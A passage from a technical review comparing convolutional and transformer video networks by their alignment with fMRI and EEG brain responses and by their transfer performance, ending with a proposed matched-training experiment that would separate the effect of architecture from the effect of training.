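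They varied one property of the networks at a time:

| Property | Networks compared | Early visual cortex | Later regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal modelling | 41 that combine frames and 10 that don't, all trained on Kinetics-400 | higher with temporal modelling | little difference |
| Task | 10 image networks trained on actions and 41 on objects | no gain from action training | generally higher with action training |
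| Architecture | 27 CNNs and 14 transformers, all with temporal modelling | little difference overall | little difference overall |
| Training videos | the same four networks trained on Kinetics-400 or SSv2 | no significant difference | Kinetics-400 higher in two face-related regions |

These results use each network's best layer. A plausible reason for the effect of the training videos is that SSv2 shows hardly any faces. Because of this effect, a comparison between a Kinetics CNN and an SSv2 transformer could show a difference in face features that comes from the training videos rather than from attention.

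The two architectures differed more in which layer scored highest. In V2, an early visual area, transformers scored highest about a tenth of the way through the network and CNNs about 60% of the way. In a region that responds to bodies, CNN scores rose gradually with depth, while transformer scores were fairly stable until the classification layer, where they rose sharply. UniFormer, which combines convolution and attention, fell between the two groups.

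Attention across time can't be the whole explanation, because image CNNs and image transformers showed the same contrast in early visual areas. Sartzetaki and colleagues suggest that the CNNs' late peak may be related to the moving stimuli, as earlier fMRI work with still images didn't find it. Map resolution is another possibility. An early CNN layer has a fine grid, so moving an object slightly can change many of its values, whereas an ordinary transformer has a coarse grid from the first layer. Averaging each CNN map down to 14 by 14 positions before running RSA would test this.

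Training also differed between the two groups. All 41 networks learned from Kinetics-400 labels, but four of the six versions of CSN, a CNN, had earlier training on IG65M, a much larger video collection. One of these four ranked highest in LOC, a region involved in object recognition. VideoMAE had self-supervised training first, and a version tested without the later training on labels scored significantly lower in every region. This comparison covers only one model, but it changes the training while keeping the architecture the same.

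Gamal and colleagues found a clearer difference between architectures. They compared more than 35 networks with fMRI recordings, and CNNs predicted early and middle visual regions better than transformers did, except for MViT. The other video transformers came from only three families: TimeSformer, OmniMAE and the masked autoencoder stMAE. The last two learned by reconstruction, so the group differs from the CNNs in training as well as architecture. MViT, which starts with a fine grid and makes it coarser in stages, was also among the best networks for V2 in the study by Sartzetaki and colleagues. Both results suggest that processing at several resolutions may matter more for predicting early visual areas than the choice between convolution and attention.

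Two networks can have equal brain scores without being alike. If each network's dissimilarities correlate at 0.3 with those of a brain region, the two networks' dissimilarities could correlate with each other at anywhere from −0.82 to 1. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares a network's pattern of scores across brain regions with the pattern found when one person's brain is scored against another's.

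In these fMRI datasets, each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, also has a single value per video, so the recordings can't show whether a network's features change at the same moments as the brain's. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, is fast enough to show this. Sartzetaki, Zonneveld and colleagues used it in a later study, *The Human Brain as a Dynamic Mixture of Expert Models*, which compared EEG responses to short videos with the features of more than 100 networks, moment by moment. Responses at the back of the head first matched static object features, then features that combine frames. State space models, which process a sequence by updating a running state, best matched the intermediate responses there. They are neither 3D CNNs nor transformers, so this result favours neither attention nor convolution.

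### Performance on unfamiliar videos and tasks

Behaviour provides more indirect evidence, because networks that learn different features may succeed and fail on different tasks. *SEVERE++* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten self-supervised training methods for a 3D CNN, R(2+1)D-18, and seven for a transformer, ViT-Base. Every method used Kinetics-400 without labels. The study also included a version of each network trained with labels, and five transformers trained on videos or images with text.

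The networks were then trained further on other datasets. The table gives the best self-supervised result of each kind on each test, so one column combines results from several methods. Figures are accuracies unless marked otherwise.

| Test | 3D CNN, self-supervised | Transformer, self-supervised | 3D CNN, labels | Transformer, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | 60.2% | 71.1% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
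| EPIC-Kitchens-100, verbs | 43.6% | 63.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| NTU-60, actions filmed in a laboratory | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 87.2% |
| Gym-99, gymnastics | 92.8% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 76.5% |
| Gym-99, 1,000 training clips | 44.6% | 32.8% | 51.2% | 23.8% |
| UCF101, 1,000 training clips | 77.8% | 82.9% | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Leaps, jumps and hops | 80.1% | 57.0% | 79.0% | 35.7% |
| Circles on the uneven bars | 91.0% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 63.1% |
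| Playing forwards or backwards | 87.0% | 98.9% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| Counting repetitions (error, lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.152 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Several actions per video, Charades (mean average precision) | 12.2 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 17.3 |

Thoker and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust to changes of domain and task, while CNNs do better on fine-grained actions and with few training examples. The best self-supervised transformer beat the best 3D CNN by about 11 points on SSv2 and 20 on EPIC-Kitchens-100, which fits the claim about domains. But the best 3D CNN was slightly ahead on NTU-60 and Gym-99, which also differ from Kinetics. Transformers did better on the other tasks except repetition counting.

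CNNs have a 23-point advantage on leaps, jumps and hops, but none on circles on the uneven bars. Both tests are small, with about 1,900 training clips in the first and about 3,500 in the second, so an advantage on fine-grained actions may really be an advantage with little data. Results from models trained from scratch on the uneven-bar circles support this, with the 3D CNN reaching 82.3% and the transformer 11.3%. Loss of fine detail during pre-training can't explain the transformer's failure here, because it had no pre-training.

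CNNs don't always outperform transformers on small datasets. With 1,000 UCF101 clips, the best self-supervised transformer beat the best self-supervised CNN by 5 points. UCF101 resembles Kinetics, so the transformer may have needed to learn less from the new clips.

The networks also received different inputs. The 3D CNN took 32 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, while the video-only transformers took 16 frames of 224 by 224, which is twice as many pixels in total. More frames could help a network distinguish two similar leaps, and more pixels could help it recognise a small kitchen object. The transformers' further training also used stronger image augmentation, which changes or mixes the training clips so that the network doesn't memorise them.

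These results are weak evidence about the networks' features before further training. VideoMAE reached 80.0% on Kinetics-400 when researchers trained all of its weights, but only 20.7% when they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. Tubelet-Contrast was one of the best CNN methods after further training, yet its frozen features gave only 7.2% on Kinetics-400. A researcher who interprets a frozen network therefore can't assume that its features explain its accuracy after every layer has adapted.

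### Separating architecture from training

Many comparisons pair a label-trained 3D CNN with a self-supervised transformer, so they can't isolate the effect of attention. The SSv2 results of Thoker and colleagues show how misleading such a pair can be:

| | Trained on Kinetics labels | Trained by masked reconstruction (VideoMAE) |
|---|---|---|
| 3D CNN | 60.8% | not tested |
| Transformer | 59.5% | 68.6% |

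The VideoMAE transformer leads the label-trained CNN by 7.8 points, and on these figures the lead comes entirely from how the transformer was trained. When both networks learned from labels, the transformer was 1.3 points behind. Training it on reconstruction instead added 9.1 points.

A general conclusion would require the missing result for a 3D CNN trained by masked reconstruction. If that CNN reached 60%, the transformer would lead by 8.6 points under the same objective, so attention would help when combined with reconstruction. If the CNN reached 70%, the transformer would be behind. Results from label training alone can't show which is true.

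The same calculation gives a different result for leaps, jumps and hops. VideoMAE scored 42.8%, 36.2 points below the label-trained CNN. The label-trained transformer was 43.3 points below the CNN, so training by reconstruction reduced that gap by 7.1 points. The difference in training doesn't explain the CNN's lead here, although the different frames, resolutions and augmentation still might.

Differences in training data and frame sampling can also confound comparisons of internal measurements between architectures. Kowal and colleagues found different balances of static and dynamic information in the same architecture after training on different datasets, and the networks that Zonneveld and colleagues compared received frames at different intervals.

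### A matched comparison

A fair test would train a 3D CNN and a transformer on the same videos, once with labels and once with a self-supervised objective. Masked reconstruction is a poor choice of self-supervised objective here because only the transformer can omit the hidden patches from its input. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for clips from the same video, uses complete clips, so it works for both architectures. These four training runs would fill all four cells of the table above with comparable networks.

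Both networks should receive the same frames, at the same resolution and with the same augmentation. Their parameter counts should also be close, but networks with similar parameter counts can require different amounts of computation. Sartzetaki and colleagues found that networks requiring more computation tended to have lower brain scores in several late regions, with a correlation of −0.49 in one of them. This is a reason to train networks of several sizes and compare them both at equal parameter counts and at equal computation, although the correlation doesn't show that computation lowers the score.

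Comparing layers at the same relative depth is a reasonable starting point, but the depth chosen can change the result. In V2, a comparison at 10% depth would favour transformers and one at 60% would favour CNNs. Researchers should therefore report results across all depths. If they also want to compare each network's best layer, they can choose it on one set of videos and measure it on another, so that chance doesn't favour the network with more layers.

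Several training runs are necessary because two networks with the same design can learn different features. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between two architectures has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run of each and 0.6 points with five runs of each. Adding test videos doesn't reduce this source of error. Repeated runs also provide a reference for CKA. If two runs of the same transformer score 0.8, a score of 0.75 between that transformer and a 3D CNN would mean that the two architectures are nearly as similar as two runs of the transformer.

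Hybrid models would help to identify which part of attention matters. One possible series is:

1. A transformer in which every token can attend to the whole clip.
2. The same transformer with attention limited to a block of 3 by 3 by 3 neighbouring tokens.
3. The same blocks with attention weights that training sets once and that don't depend on the video.
4. A 3D convolution over those blocks, which also mixes channels differently at each offset.

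The first step removes long reach, the second removes the dependence on content, and the third changes how the network combines channels. A difference in curvature or direction selectivity that appeared only at the first step would support the locality explanation. UniFormer is less suitable here because its reach and depth change together.

No video study described so far meets all these conditions. The architecture comparison by Sartzetaki and colleagues comes closest in scale, with 41 networks and a shared set of labels. The label-trained pair in *SEVERE++* is more closely matched in training, but it includes only one network of each kind, and the two take different inputs.

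Research on still images has gone further. *A Large-scale Examination of Inductive Biases Shaping High-level Visual Representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared image networks with fMRI recordings. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), CNNs and transformers matched the brain's object-recognition pathway about equally well when trained under matched conditions. The training objective and training images mattered more than architecture. Like most brain comparisons, though, this one used each network's best-matching layer, so it could miss differences in how the networks reach similar scores.

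Baghel and colleagues compared every layer of six CNNs and two transformers with EEG responses to 200 images. Both kinds of network had similar correlations with the EEG in early and middle layers, but in deeper layers the correlations fell for the CNNs and not for the transformers. To separate the effects of architecture and training objective, the researchers compared pairs of networks that shared one or the other. Two CNNs with the same architecture, one trained with labels and one without, had almost identical correlations of 0.670 and 0.673. A CNN and a transformer that were both trained to match images with text gave different results until the researchers kept the transformer's patch tokens separate instead of pooling them.

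Baghel and colleagues conclude that architecture, not the training objective, caused the difference. The pairs only partly support this. If keeping the patch tokens separate changes the result, how researchers extract the features is a third factor alongside architecture and training. A video study would have to choose whether to keep features separate across time as well as space.
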